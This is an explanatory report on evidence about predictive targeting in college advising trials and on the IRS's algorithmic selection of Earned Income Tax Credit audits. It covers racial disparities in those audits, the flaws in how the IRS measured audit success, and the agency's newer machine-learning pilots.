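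The other ten universities also stopped after three years. Ithaka S+R mostly describes Georgia State's programme as lasting six years, but says in one passage that it ended in spring 2020, after four. Georgia State's advisers did not contact students more often than advisers elsewhere did. Ithaka S+R credits better alerts and support systems instead, though it did not test that explanation separately.

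Ohio State and Kansas started from about the same graduation rate as Georgia State and saw no improvement, so a low starting rate is not enough to produce a gain. Liu and colleagues cite Georgia State's 7-point gain as evidence for data-driven advising without mentioning the null result for the whole trial. A college planning to copy the programme should expect a result closer to the overall one unless it can also copy Georgia State's conditions.

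### What the advisers added

At Georgia State, an alert has no effect until an adviser responds. According to The EDU Ledger's *The Algorithm in the Advising Office*, the university's system sends advisers more than 100,000 alerts a year, and advisers choose whether to respond with a phone call, a meeting, a text or a routine email.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, used the trial's records to study these choices. The five MAAPS advisers at Georgia State had logged 5,269 meetings, ticking which of 20 actions they took, and had written 1,888 comments. The researchers had no record of the risk scores, so they could not see when an adviser followed or overrode the system, or measure whether doing so made the predictions more accurate.

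They asked instead whether advisers' actions were related to students' later results in ways that the enrolment data could not explain. They paired students with nearly identical enrolment data, such as school grades and family finances, and randomly swapped the advisers' actions within pairs to create many shuffled datasets. If an action matches outcomes better in the real data than in nearly all the shuffled datasets, either the adviser knew something the enrolment data did not contain or the action itself changed the outcome.

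Five advising actions were linked to students' marks or to whether they returned the next term. Working on a degree plan was associated with high marks in the same term, and recommending a schedule was associated with returning the next term. Correcting a schedule, warning about slow progress and asking a student to book an appointment were all associated with lower marks, probably because advisers take these steps when a student is in trouble. Advising actions in the first year had no detectable link to results after four years.

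The five actions made up 5,615 of the 8,385 that advisers logged, which is why Schechtman and colleagues describe two thirds of interventions as potentially "expertly targeted". That share is best read as an upper limit, because it counts every use of the five actions, including routine ones. Advisers recommended a schedule to most students, and students who ask for next term's schedule probably intend to return anyway. The pairing also ignored marks earned after enrolment, so an adviser who reacted to a bad mark, or to an alert about it, would seem to have private knowledge.

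The comments are better evidence that advisers knew things a model would not. One adviser arranged classes close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. But a college could easily record some of what advisers knew and add it to its model. Of the 166 reasons that advisers gave for asking a student to book an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, typically a missed or unbooked appointment.

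Schechtman and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. All the logs come from advised students, so they cannot show that the advisers' judgement produced the gain in graduation. *Human versus Machine*, a study of a national college advising programme, found that advisers' predictions were slightly more accurate than an algorithm's. But the predictions were about the quality of the college that high-achieving students from lower-income families would attend, not about who would drop out.

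### Predicting risk and predicting benefit

If a college can help only 100 of 300 students, its advisers need to know how much each student would benefit from help, which a risk score does not estimate.

| Group | Graduate without help | Graduate with help | Extra graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Medium risk | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Low risk | 90 | 92 | 2 |

In an invented example, a college that used a flawless risk score to give all its help to the high-risk group would gain two extra graduates, while helping the medium-risk group would produce ten. A more intensive programme might help the high-risk group most. If nobody has received the help before, past records cannot show which group would benefit most, so the college would have to try it on some students and compare them with others.

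*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses data from two pilots that the City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 ran in 2017 and 2018. The pilots covered more than 53,000 community college students who had not yet renewed their application for federal financial aid. Randomly chosen students received extra emails and texts reminding them to renew. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline by 6.4 percentage points in the first year (interval 5.2 to 7.6), from 37 percent, and by 12.1 points in the second (10.7 to 13.5), from 38 percent.

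Athey and colleagues then used the trial data to calculate what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only some of the students. Choosing those least likely to apply, as a risk score would, did very poorly. Choosing those most likely to apply did well, and starting with students in the middle did best. With their preferred method, reminding half the students would have achieved about 75 percent of the gain from reminding everyone. For 2017, that is about 48 extra applications per 1,000 students, compared with 32 from reminding a random half and 64 from reminding everyone.

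Their preferred method uses little more than a prediction of how likely each student is to apply without a reminder. It assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds by the same factor. A factor of 1.3, which matches the 2017 average, would raise a 5 percent chance to 6.4 percent, a 50 percent chance to 56.5 percent and a 95 percent chance to 96.1 percent. Students near the middle gain most because a small push can change what they do. A more flexible method, which searched for groups that responded differently, did worse because its estimates were too noisy.

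No college tried the targeted lists on new students, and applying for aid on time is a much smaller step than finishing a degree. The result also does not prove that colleges should ignore the students at highest risk. Athey and colleagues suggest developing other messages for students who do not respond to reminders, and some may need money or tutoring instead.

Ranking students by benefit would still leave some without help. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show mathematically that when an agency serves people strictly in rank order, the relative gap between groups in who gets help can grow without limit as places become scarcer. They contrast this with reserving a share of places for each category.

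### Other tests in colleges

Few colleges have run randomised trials of help targeted by risk score. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) describes one, by Herodotou and co-workers (2020), that randomly offered motivational contact to students with a 31 to 40 percent predicted chance of completing. Significantly more of the contacted students stayed than of those not contacted. This fits the New York finding, but the trial left out students with lower or higher scores, so it cannot show who would have benefited most.

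Susnjak and colleagues studied a routine deployment at Massey University in New Zealand, where a model with an AUC of 0.89 scores every student daily. Staff contacted 1,859 undergraduates by email, phone or text between 2022 and 2024, most of them only once. The researchers matched each contacted student to others on the same programme who had a similar score in the month before the contact.

Some students stop studying without telling the university, and comparing them with students whom staff could still reach would make almost any contact look effective. Matching on recent scores addresses this problem because the model uses daily online activity, so a student's estimated chance of success drops when they stop studying. Contacted students failed fewer courses and earned higher grades than their matches, but the gain in progress towards a degree was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.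 Staff chose whom to contact, and matching cannot remove differences in motivation that the records do not capture.

The matched studies that Susnjak and colleagues review also had mixed results. At the University of Newcastle, more students passed a course after staff began using an analytics system, with the strongest effect among those with low entry scores, but average marks and withdrawals did not clearly change. The study compared 2021 students with 2019 students, so the pandemic may have affected the results. In a first-year biology course of about 1,000 students in western Canada, automated personal advice had small effects that depended on the matching method.

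Earlier systems in schools used fixed rules, such as a cut-off for attendance, instead of a trained model. The 73-school trial described above tested one such system. After a year, 10 percent of pupils in the schools using it were chronically absent, compared with 14 percent in the other schools, and 21 percent had failed a course, compared with 26 percent. The share of pupils with a low average mark did not change.

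### Three explanations for a null result

A trial may find no effect because it is too small. To reliably detect the two-point gain reported above for the high-risk group, a college would need about 6,500 students in each arm, compared with about 390 for the ten-point gain in the medium-risk group. No MAAPS campus had more than about 1,100 students in total, so each could reliably detect only effects of around eight points or more. The trial as a whole was large enough to detect an average gain of three points, so its size does not explain its null result.

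The model may have predicted poorly, either by flagging students who were doing fine or by ranking one group wrongly, as Virginia's course model did. The comparison group's results could help check this, because they show how students do without the extra help. Ithaka S+R published no accuracy figures for the alerts. At Georgia State, even the comparison group received some outreach based on data, which would make such a check less clear.

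Weak help is the best-supported explanation for the overall result. Students may never have met the adviser, or the meetings may have changed nothing. Contact records from MAAPS show that some students at several campuses never met the adviser. In Wisconsin, the effect of the dropout label was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the researchers had no data on what help followed the label.

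**The help may have gone to students it could not benefit.** Even with accurate scores and diligent advisers, the flagged students may need something an adviser can't provide, or may be going to graduate anyway. About 70 percent of the MAAPS students would have graduated without the programme. Testing this explanation requires comparing the effect of help at different levels of risk, so the trial must include students with high, medium and low scores.

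A trial that randomises help among students at every level of risk can test all three explanations if staff also record what help each student received. Measuring what the score itself adds requires a different randomised trial, in which advisers have the same amount of time but some work from the model's list and others from a simpler one, such as a list of students with low marks. Neither MAAPS nor the New York pilots made this comparison.

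## How the IRS picked Earned Income Tax Credit claims to audit

Until 2024 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, used a two-stage automated system to choose which claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) to audit. A low-income family whose return is audited may wait months for its refund, whereas a student flagged by a college is offered help. The system was in routine use, and researchers can judge it better than most deployed systems because the IRS also audits a random sample of returns every year.

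### Who can claim the credit

The EITC is a refundable credit that tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. About 31 million households receive it, at a cost of $64 billion a year. As a worker's earnings increase, the credit rises, levels off and then falls. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the rules for 2014, the year most of the study covers. The maximum credit that year was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more, and a single taxpayer could claim with an income of up to $46,997.

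Most of the complications concern children. The child must be related to the claimant, for example as a son, stepdaughter, grandchild, niece or brother, must live with the claimant for more than half the year, and must be under 19, or under 24 if a full-time student. A man who supports his unmarried partner's child from an earlier relationship cannot claim that child. If two relatives in the same home both qualify to claim a child, further rules decide between them. The government estimates that around a quarter of EITC spending is paid in error, and many observers blame the complicated rules.

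In 2014 the IRS audited about 1.4 percent of EITC returns and 0.3 percent of all others. The higher rate goes back to a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration, which preserved funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. The IRS conducted 94 percent of the EITC audits by letter, asking for proof of some part of the claim and generally disallowing that part if the taxpayer didn't answer in time. In about two thirds of EITC audits, the IRS held back the refund until the audit was over. Tom Hertz, an IRS researcher who worked on the Elzayn study, said in 2023 that this can take six to nine months, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Research finds algorithms, unscrupulous preparers behind audit bias*.

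### From a tax return to an audit letter

According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, IRS staff first decided how many audits of each type to do each month. They used a planning tool that drew on the results of past audits, including the money gained, the time taken and the share of taxpayers who replied. The staff hours available limited how many audits they could do.

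Incoming returns then passed through the Dependent Database, a program that the IRS introduced in 2001 and that consists mainly of rules experts wrote by hand. Some rules use only the return itself, such as those on filing status or types of income. Others compare the children on the return with two outside files. The Federal Case Registry, from the Department of Health and Human Services, records child-support orders and custody. Kidlink, from the Social Security Administration, links children to the parents recorded at birth. The program automatically flagged a return if either file contradicted it, and was less likely to flag a return that the files seemed to confirm.

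A second model, Systems Research and Application, scored the flagged returns. The IRS had introduced it in 2009 after searching old audits for patterns that predicted the result. It contained 44 rules that predicted a change to the return, each with a confidence value for the strength of its prediction. The model calculated a return's risk score from the number of rules the return triggered and the sum of their confidence values.

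Finally, the program selected returns for audit from the highest score down until it had filled the quota. No examiner reviewed the selections. About three quarters of the EITC returns audited for 2014 came through the Dependent Database, and the rest came through other programmes.

### Faults in the rules and the data

GAO found that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores differed by the taxpayer's sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. It warned that this could skew the selection of claims for audit but did not report which sex had the higher scores.

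The second model could also rank a return lower for breaking more rules. GAO does not give the formula, but a simple average would have this effect. For example, a return that broke one rule with a confidence value of 0.9 would average 0.9. A return that broke the same rule and another with a value of 0.5 would average 0.7, so the IRS would audit it after the first.

The outside files had weaknesses. In 2011 the IRS concluded that the Federal Case Registry was not reliable enough to justify rejecting claims automatically, but it kept using the registry to decide whose refunds to hold for an audit. Custody records go out of date unless parents report changes. Kidlink generally covers only children born after 1998, and it lists only parents, so it cannot confirm a claim by a grandmother or an uncle.

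Kidlink also lacks the Social Security numbers of many fathers. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that, among claimants with children in 2014, the father's number was missing for 53.6 percent of Black claimants and 36.9 percent of other claimants. The mother's was missing for about 15 percent of each group. Birth certificates are more likely to name the father if the parents are married, and marriage rates are lower among Black parents. A Black father who claimed his own child was therefore less likely to have a record that supported his claim.

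The IRS reviewed the Dependent Database every year, but GAO found no guidance on checking it for bias between groups. The IRS measured success mainly by a low share of audits ending without a change, and it counted unanswered letters as changes. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations. In January 2025 it told GAO that it expected to finish checking the reliability of both outside files by that July.

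### Inferring race from names and addresses

The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, and legal limits make it hard to match tax files with census answers. To compare audit rates, Elzayn and colleagues estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from three facts, namely first name, surname and census block group, an area of about 600 to 3,000 people. The method is called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. It starts with the odds for the whole population and multiplies them by how much more common each fact is among Black people than among others:

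odds of being Black = overall odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

About 12 percent of Americans are Black, so the odds that a randomly chosen American is Black are 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.14. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname is three times as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the taxpayer's block group. Multiplying the odds by 2, 3 and 4 gives about 3.3, which is a probability of 77 percent.

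The multiplication assumes that the three facts are unrelated within each racial group, which is probably untrue. To test the result, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, where people had stated their race. The probabilities were close to the actual shares, but somewhat too low for EITC claimants.

The researchers could not tell from a probability whether a taxpayer was Black, so they calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method counts a taxpayer with a 70 percent probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. Suppose 100 taxpayers all have that probability, 70 of them are Black, and the IRS audits five people, all Black. The method assigns 3.5 of those audits to Black taxpayers and 1.5 to non-Black taxpayers, so it underestimates the gap.

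The second method fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 100 percent, and uses the slope as the gap. It makes the gap look too large if people with distinctively Black names, or in mostly Black areas, face more audits whatever their own race, perhaps because they are poorer. Elzayn and colleagues proved how far each estimate is from the truth:

weighted estimate = true gap − (link between race and audits among people with the same probability) ÷ (variance of race)

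slope estimate = true gap + (link between probability and audits among people of the same race) ÷ (variance of the probability)

Each link is measured as an average covariance, which is positive when the two things tend to rise together. If both links are positive, the true gap must lie between the two estimates. Both were positive in the North Carolina data, for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants.

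### A gap of three to five times

The researchers applied both methods to about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

| | Lower estimate of the gap | Upper estimate of the gap | Black audit rate ÷ non-Black audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 0.81 | 1.34 | 2.9 to 4.7 |
| EITC claimants | 1.96 | 2.90 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
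| Taxpayers not claiming the EITC | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

For people who did not claim the EITC, the true value could be higher than the upper figure, because the voter data did not clearly support the second condition for them.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than others, but that explains only about a fifth of the overall gap in audit rates. By the researchers' preferred calculation, 70 to 73 percent of the gap comes from different audit rates among EITC claimants, though other reasonable methods put that share anywhere from 32 to 83 percent. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), based on an earlier version of the paper, reports that Black taxpayers made 21 percent of EITC claims and received 43 percent of EITC audits. Single men claiming dependents, the claimants who most need a birth record that names the father, had the highest audit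 rates, at 7.73 percent for Black men and 3.46 percent for others.

The gap hardly changed when the researchers inferred race from addresses alone or corrected the probabilities with the voter data, and they found similar gaps in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018. GAO judged the study reliable for its purposes but noted that the data on first names came from mortgage applications, which leave out people who never apply to buy a home. *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2025) tested the same technique on tax records that did include race. The technique overstated the chance that non-White people were White and so understated differences in the EITC between White and non-White taxpayers. The paper did not test the bounds on audit rates, but the error suggests that the method is more likely to miss a real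 gap than to show a false one.

In May 2023 Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency did not and would not consider race in choosing audits, and that its early findings supported the study. By September the IRS (2023) had validated the study's general findings and found that the gap was fairly stable over time. That work wasn't fully independent, since Hertz took part in both studies.

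### What random audits make possible

Ordinary audits cannot explain the gap because they find errors only on the returns the IRS chose to audit, a problem known as selective labels. The researchers instead used the National Research Program, which audits a random sample of 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year almost line by line. They pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and weighted them to represent all taxpayers.

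The first use of the sample was to compare people who had underpaid by similar amounts. The calculation follows from Bayes' rule:

audit rate at a given level of underpayment = group's overall audit rate × (share of its audited members at that level ÷ share of all its members at that level)

Suppose the IRS audits 3 percent of a group, and 20 percent of the people it audits underpaid by about $3,000, compared with 10 percent of the whole group. The audit rate for people who underpaid by that amount is 3 × (20 ÷ 10), or 6 percent. The 10 percent figure can come from random audits but not from the IRS's ordinary audits. Elzayn and colleagues divided underpayment by EITC claimants into ten levels and found that Black claimants had a higher audit rate at every level, so differences in the amounts people underpaid cannot account for the whole gap in audit rates.

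The second use was to test other ways of choosing audits on past records. The researchers treated the randomly audited EITC returns as if they were the whole population, ranked them by some target and "audited" the top 1.45 percent, the real EITC audit rate. Because every return in the sample already had an audit result, they could see what audits chosen by each ranking would have found.

### Which errors the IRS looked for

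The IRS officially used the Dependent Database to find people who did not meet the rules for refundable credits. Claimants can also underpay by hiding income or inventing deductions, so the researchers compared this aim with that of finding underpayment from any source. For each aim, they ranked returns first by the true amounts, as if the IRS knew them in advance, and then by a random forest's predictions. They trained the forest on the random audits, using mostly the same information as the IRS. The audit rates below use the lower estimate of the gap.

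| How the audits are chosen | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total of unpaid tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total of unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Selecting audits to find overclaimed credits produced a gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants close to the real one. Selecting them to find all unpaid tax reversed the gap, so other claimants would have been audited at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants. The IRS keeps its formula secret, so the researchers cannot show directly that its target caused the gap. But its real audits were closely related to predicted credit overclaims and much less so to predicted unpaid tax.

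The two targets select different people because a credit has a maximum and hidden income does not. Suppose one claimant wrongly lists three children and receives $6,000 too much. Another hides $70,000 of business income, receiving $3,000 of undeserved credit and avoiding $17,000 of tax. Ranking them by overclaimed credits puts the first claimant on top, although the second cost the government more than three times as much.

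In the random audits, wrongly claimed dependents were more common among Black claimants, while the largest amounts of understated business income were more common among non-Black claimants. When the researchers chose returns by the true amount of overclaimed credits, 80 percent contained a wrongly claimed dependent, 27 percent understated business income, and the average underpayment per audit was $9,595. When they chose by total unpaid tax, 27 percent contained a wrongly claimed dependent, 86 percent understated business income, and the average underpayment was $22,578.

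The IRS also has to choose whether to rank returns by the size of the error or by the chance that there is one. A model that predicted whether a claimant had underpaid by at least $100 selected a larger share of Black claimants than one that predicted the total amount of unpaid tax. Anyone can make a small error, but people on low incomes have less opportunity to make large ones. The choice matters for an agency that judges itself by how few audits end without a change, because a $150 mistake then counts the same as a $15,000 one.

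The cost-prediction tool that Obermeyer and co-workers studied also went wrong because of what it was built to predict. Its developers used medical spending as a stand-in for illness, whereas the IRS was deliberately looking for overclaimed credits. A model that predicted overclaimed credits more accurately would have made fewer mistakes, but it would still have selected for the kind of error that is more common among Black claimants.

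### The part of the gap that better predictions could close

The actual gap was 1.96 points. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits, the gap would still have been 1.08 points. The study's model produced a gap of 1.75 points, so prediction errors probably account for much of the difference between 1.08 and 1.96.

They also used the random audit findings to check the Dependent Database's measure of whether a claimed child broke the relationship or residency rule. The table covers EITC claimants with dependents.

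| | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 29% | 19% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 3% |
| Miss rate | 76% | 84% |

Both differences raise the audit rate for Black claimants, but they do not prove that the measure was biased. Chouldechova's equation leads us to expect a higher false positive rate in the group where the problem is more common. The table implies that about two thirds of the flags were right for Black claimants and between half and three fifths for others, so a flag was at least as reliable for Black claimants. In both groups, the measure missed most of the people who broke the rule.

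The missing data on fathers is stronger evidence of an avoidable fault, because it leaves the IRS knowing less about one group. Another test suggests that the IRS could have narrowed the racial gap in audit rates without changing its target. Elzayn and colleagues took the 20 inputs that mattered most to their own model and removed the six that differed most by race. At the 2014 audit rate, the retrained model found nearly as much underpayment with a much smaller racial gap. The IRS's model may have had different inputs, so the same six might not matter there.

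Hertz identified two further causes of the gap in audit rates. To meet weekly audit quotas, the IRS sometimes went too far down its ranking, which made the audits less accurate and seems to have widened the gap. Better scheduling has largely solved this. The other cause was dishonest or careless tax preparers. In 2019, about 17 million returns, about 6 million of them with EITC claims, came from preparers whom the IRS had identified as unscrupulous, and their clients were disproportionately from minority communities. Leaving those returns out reduced the gap by about 21 percent.

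### The case for auditing credits by letter

The IRS had reasons to focus on wrongly claimed credits. In the random audits, an estimated 27 percent of Black EITC claimants and 16 percent of others had wrongly claimed dependents. An agency trying to protect the credit would therefore have audited Black claimants more often even if it made no mistakes. Part of the gap comes from the rules Congress wrote, which suit married parents living with their own children better than other families. IRS officials also told GAO that refundable credits have high rates of improper payment, which federal law requires the agency to report and try to reduce. Elzayn and colleagues argue that no law makes the IRS put credits ahead of other unpaid tax.

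Letter audits are also cheap. The IRS spent an average of $23 in staff time auditing an EITC return without substantial business income and $370 auditing one with it. Returns with substantial business income would make up 3 percent of the audits selected by a model designed to find overclaimed credits, compared with 93 percent for a model designed to find all unpaid tax. Switching from the first model to the second would raise the average cost per audit from about $33 to about $345.

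Choosing returns by predicting all unpaid tax would also find about $4,200 more per audit, so the change would recover many times its cost if the IRS had the money and trained staff to make it. With a fixed budget, however, the IRS could do only about a tenth as many of these audits, and each dollar spent on them would find about $30, compared with about $180 for audits aimed at credits. The $30 is probably too low, because an agency doing fewer audits would choose only the largest cases. But Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns in the short term, and their figures do not show that it would then find more unpaid tax overall.

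Switching the model's target from overclaimed credits to all unpaid tax would not obviously lead to more audits of compliant taxpayers. With either target, about 90 percent of the returns in the predicted top 1.45 percent contained some underpayment. Hertz argued that avoiding audits of compliant taxpayers should remain the main aim for EITC claims, since a mistaken audit can delay a refund that a family needs to live on.

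The cost of a letter audit also doesn't include its later effects. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that face-to-face audits generally make people report more accurately in later years, while letter audits sometimes have the opposite effect. Elzayn and colleagues add that an audit can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. If the IRS could also check business income and deductions by letter, it could pursue larger sums at a lower cost, and in 2023 it was studying whether this was possible.

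## The IRS's new audit-selection models and their pilots

In 2024 the IRS replaced the 44-rule model it had used to rank EITC returns for audit, and it has since developed two more machine-learning models to pilot. Whether they are improvements depends on what the agency counts as a successful audit.

### What the no-change rate counts

The no-change rate is the share of audits that leave the return as filed. These audits are false alarms, so the IRS tries to keep the rate low. Officials told GAO that a low rate is also a sign of fairness, because it means the agency is not burdening people who filed correctly.

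But the IRS also records a change when the taxpayer doesn't answer its letter, sends too little proof or never signs the final report. It calls all of these default audits. Most audits of refundable credits begin before the refund is paid, and when one of these ends in default, the IRS keeps the disputed money. In each fiscal year from 2017 to 2022, between 25 and 36 percent of Dependent Database audits closed because the taxpayer did not respond. In 2023, failure to respond accounted for about 60 percent of default audits.

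GAO asked the IRS to calculate the rate in three ways. Suppose the IRS audits 1,000 returns, and 300 of the taxpayers never reply, 200 reply but do not settle the matter, 400 reply and have an error corrected, and 100 prove that their return was right.

| Audits included | Number of audits | Ended without a change | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| All except those with no reply | 700 | 100 | 14% |
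| All except default audits | 500 | 100 | 20% |

By the agency's own count, one audit in ten would be a false alarm, and by the strictest count, one in five would be. Neither figure is the true rate, because some of the people who didn't reply or sent too little documentation were probably entitled to the money.

People have many reasons for not replying. GAO cites a report by the National Taxpayer Advocate, an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers. The report found that people on low incomes are more likely to have trouble reading or to speak limited English. They also move more often, so letters don't always reach them, and many have no bank account and therefore no statements to prove their income and expenses.

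### How a model learns to pick people who don't reply

A model trained on past audits learns to predict the changes the IRS recorded. Those changes are a proxy for wrong claims, and their errors are skewed in one direction.

Suppose the IRS audits 100 people who moved during the year and 100 who did not, and 40 claims in each group are wrong. Half of the movers and a tenth of the others never answer the audit letter. In both groups, people with correct claims are as likely not to answer as people with wrong ones.

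| | Moved house | Did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 100 | 100 |
| Claims that were wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Never replied, so recorded as a change | 50 | 10 |
| Replied, and the claim was wrong | 20 | 36 |
| All recorded changes | 70 | 46 |
| No-change rate | 30% | 54% |

A model trained on these records would give movers higher scores, although their claims were wrong no more often than other people's. If the IRS then audited only movers, its no-change rate would fall from 42 percent to 30 percent. But the audits would be no better at picking out wrong claims, and the number of people who lost a credit they were entitled to would rise from 18 to 30 in every 100 audits. As with undiagnosed depression, testing the model on other past records would not reveal the problem.

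GAO raised this concern about the planning stage, when the IRS uses earlier results to decide how many audits of each type to do. If the IRS aims for a low no-change rate, it may favour the types of return whose filers tend not to answer.

IRS officials told GAO that, according to their recent research, Black taxpayers are more likely than others not to respond to the agency's letters. The officials did not accept that this distorts the comparison between groups. They said earlier research had not suggested that many nonrespondents would qualify for the EITC. Their own newer estimates showed that noncompliance was overstated to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and for everyone else.

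That can be true even if Black taxpayers reply less often. Suppose 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of another do not reply. If 30 percent of the nonrespondents in the first group and 40 percent in the second were entitled to their credit, the records overstate noncompliance by 12 percentage points in both groups. But the result depends on knowing how many nonrespondents were entitled, and they sent the IRS no evidence. Officials acknowledged that nonrespondents are hard to study and some are probably eligible. GAO gives no figures for the estimate.

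Even if the estimate is right, it addresses only the claim of racial bias. In the example, the model would still select movers for audit because they hadn't answered letters, even if Black and other claimants moved equally often. The IRS told GAO that it planned to examine the issue by building its pilot models with and without the unanswered audits, which would be a good test.

### The scoring model of 2024

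The IRS began work on a new scoring model that uses modern machine learning in 2020, piloted it, and put it into routine use in 2024. According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, the new model works within the existing Dependent Database process. Hand-written rules still flag returns, and the new model scores them.

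In the pilot, the new model chose largely different returns from the old one and had a lower no-change rate. It also selected a high share of default audits. GAO published no numbers for these results, so nobody outside the agency can tell how much of the improvement came from finding wrong claims and how much from selecting people who don't reply. The no-change rate among people who did reply would help separate the two explanations. GAO warned that the model may still reflect bias, given the lower reply rate among Black taxpayers.

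The IRS also judged the pilot by the money the audits brought in, which GAO welcomed because the amount shows how large the errors were. But this measure may have the same flaw, because when a family does not answer, the IRS keeps the disputed part of the refund and presumably counts it as revenue protected. An unanswered letter about a $6,000 credit would then rank among the pilot's best results.

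The IRS and the Social Security Administration have reduced one of the old system's faults by filling in many of the parents' Social Security numbers that were missing from the birth records used to check claims for children. The records improved most for mothers. Many fathers' numbers are still missing, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers.

### Two more models in pilots

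TIGTA also described two machine-learning models that the IRS developed in 2024 and planned to test on real returns.

| | Credit eligibility | Business expenses |
|---|---|---|
| What the model looks for | Refundable credits claimed by people who do not qualify | Expenses claimed against self-employment income on returns with the EITC or another refundable credit |
| What the IRS would do with it | Replace the Dependent Database's rules, filters and checks on children | Test whether auditing business expenses by letter works |
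| Start | Expected in fiscal year 2025 | August 2024 |
| First results expected | About a year after the start | June 2025 |

Both pilots use audits that begin after the IRS has paid the refund, so a false alarm does not leave a family waiting for money. This timing makes the audits a fairly safe way to test a model, but it may also make the results harder to apply to ordinary EITC audits. People whose refund is on hold probably have a stronger reason to reply than people who already have it.

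The eligibility model would be the larger change because it would remove the hand-written rules. The IRS expects it to be better at finding claims for children who do not live with the claimant or lack the required relationship. But it has the same target as the old system, and in Elzayn and colleagues' tests, even perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits left just over half the racial gap. A more accurate model with this target could therefore narrow the gap but probably not remove it.

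The business-expense model follows the researchers' other approach, looking for all unpaid tax, which reversed the racial gap in their tests but made each audit far more expensive. The pilot tries to keep the cost down by asking for proof by post. Expenses suit this method because taxpayers can send receipts for them, but receipts won't reveal hidden income, so the pilot tests only part of what the researchers proposed. The IRS told TIGTA that giving priority to larger businesses might reduce the share of Black taxpayers among those eligible for audit. A lower share would not show whether the model chooses accurately from that group.

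Neither pilot has produced public results, although both expected dates have passed. It is also unclear whether the eligibility pilot ever started.

### No target for the racial gap

In September 2023 the IRS commissioner told members of Congress that, in early testing, changes to the selection process seemed to raise the return on each audit while reducing racial disparities. TIGTA's review, which ended in February 2025, found that the agency had no goals for reducing disparities in audits "by race or any other attribute". IRS managers replied that they treated the disparities reported by Elzayn and colleagues and by IRS researchers as the baseline for future comparisons.

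The IRS can use a baseline to tell whether the gap has changed, but not to decide how much change is enough. The measure of the gap also matters, because the IRS could report success by auditing fewer people without improving the model. Suppose it had cut every EITC claimant's chance of an audit by 53 percent in 2014. By the study's lower estimate, the audit rate would have fallen from 3.00 to 1.41 percent for Black claimants and from 1.04 to 0.49 percent for others. The gap would have narrowed from 1.96 to 0.92 percentage points, but Black claimants would still have been almost three times as likely to be audited.

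Officials said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk, whatever their race. This standard is reasonable, and TIGTA objected only that it was unclear how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race. The IRS could use its own random audits, as Elzayn and colleagues did.

The IRS had done a preliminary analysis of racial disparities in the audits its 2024 model selected, but told TIGTA that it would be premature to report the findings before most of the audits had closed. The agency did have to wait to learn how many selections were correct, but it could already estimate the racial makeup of the taxpayers selected, because the method infers race from names and addresses, which the agency has from the start.

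IRS officials had noticed that audit plans came out much the same whichever goal they gave most weight. For example, a plan designed to protect revenue looked like one designed to finish audits quickly. GAO took this as a sign that the IRS might be able to account for differences between groups at the planning stage without giving up much revenue, but the agency had no guidance on how to do so.

### Fewer EITC audits

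The clearest change so far is that the division that handles refundable credits cut its EITC audits by more than half in a year. It moved its staff to other work. Staff numbers in the table are planned full-time equivalents, and the fiscal year ends in September.

| | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EITC audits started | 183,607 | 86,521 |
| Other audits started | 64,526 | 160,107 |
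| Staff for EITC audits | 926 | 380 |
| Staff for other audits | 261 | 743 |

The cut was partly a response to the racial gap. It also helped the IRS follow a 2022 Treasury directive not to use new funding to raise audit rates for households with incomes below $400,000.

Reducing EITC audits probably helped Black claimants more than any change of model, since those audits accounted for most of the overall racial gap. But the division still started about 247,000 audits, almost as many as before, and nearly all the people it audits earn less than $400,000. It also audits claims for the child tax credit and the credit for health insurance premiums. TIGTA did not report the race of the people who received the additional audits, so the overall gap may have fallen by less than the EITC figures suggest.

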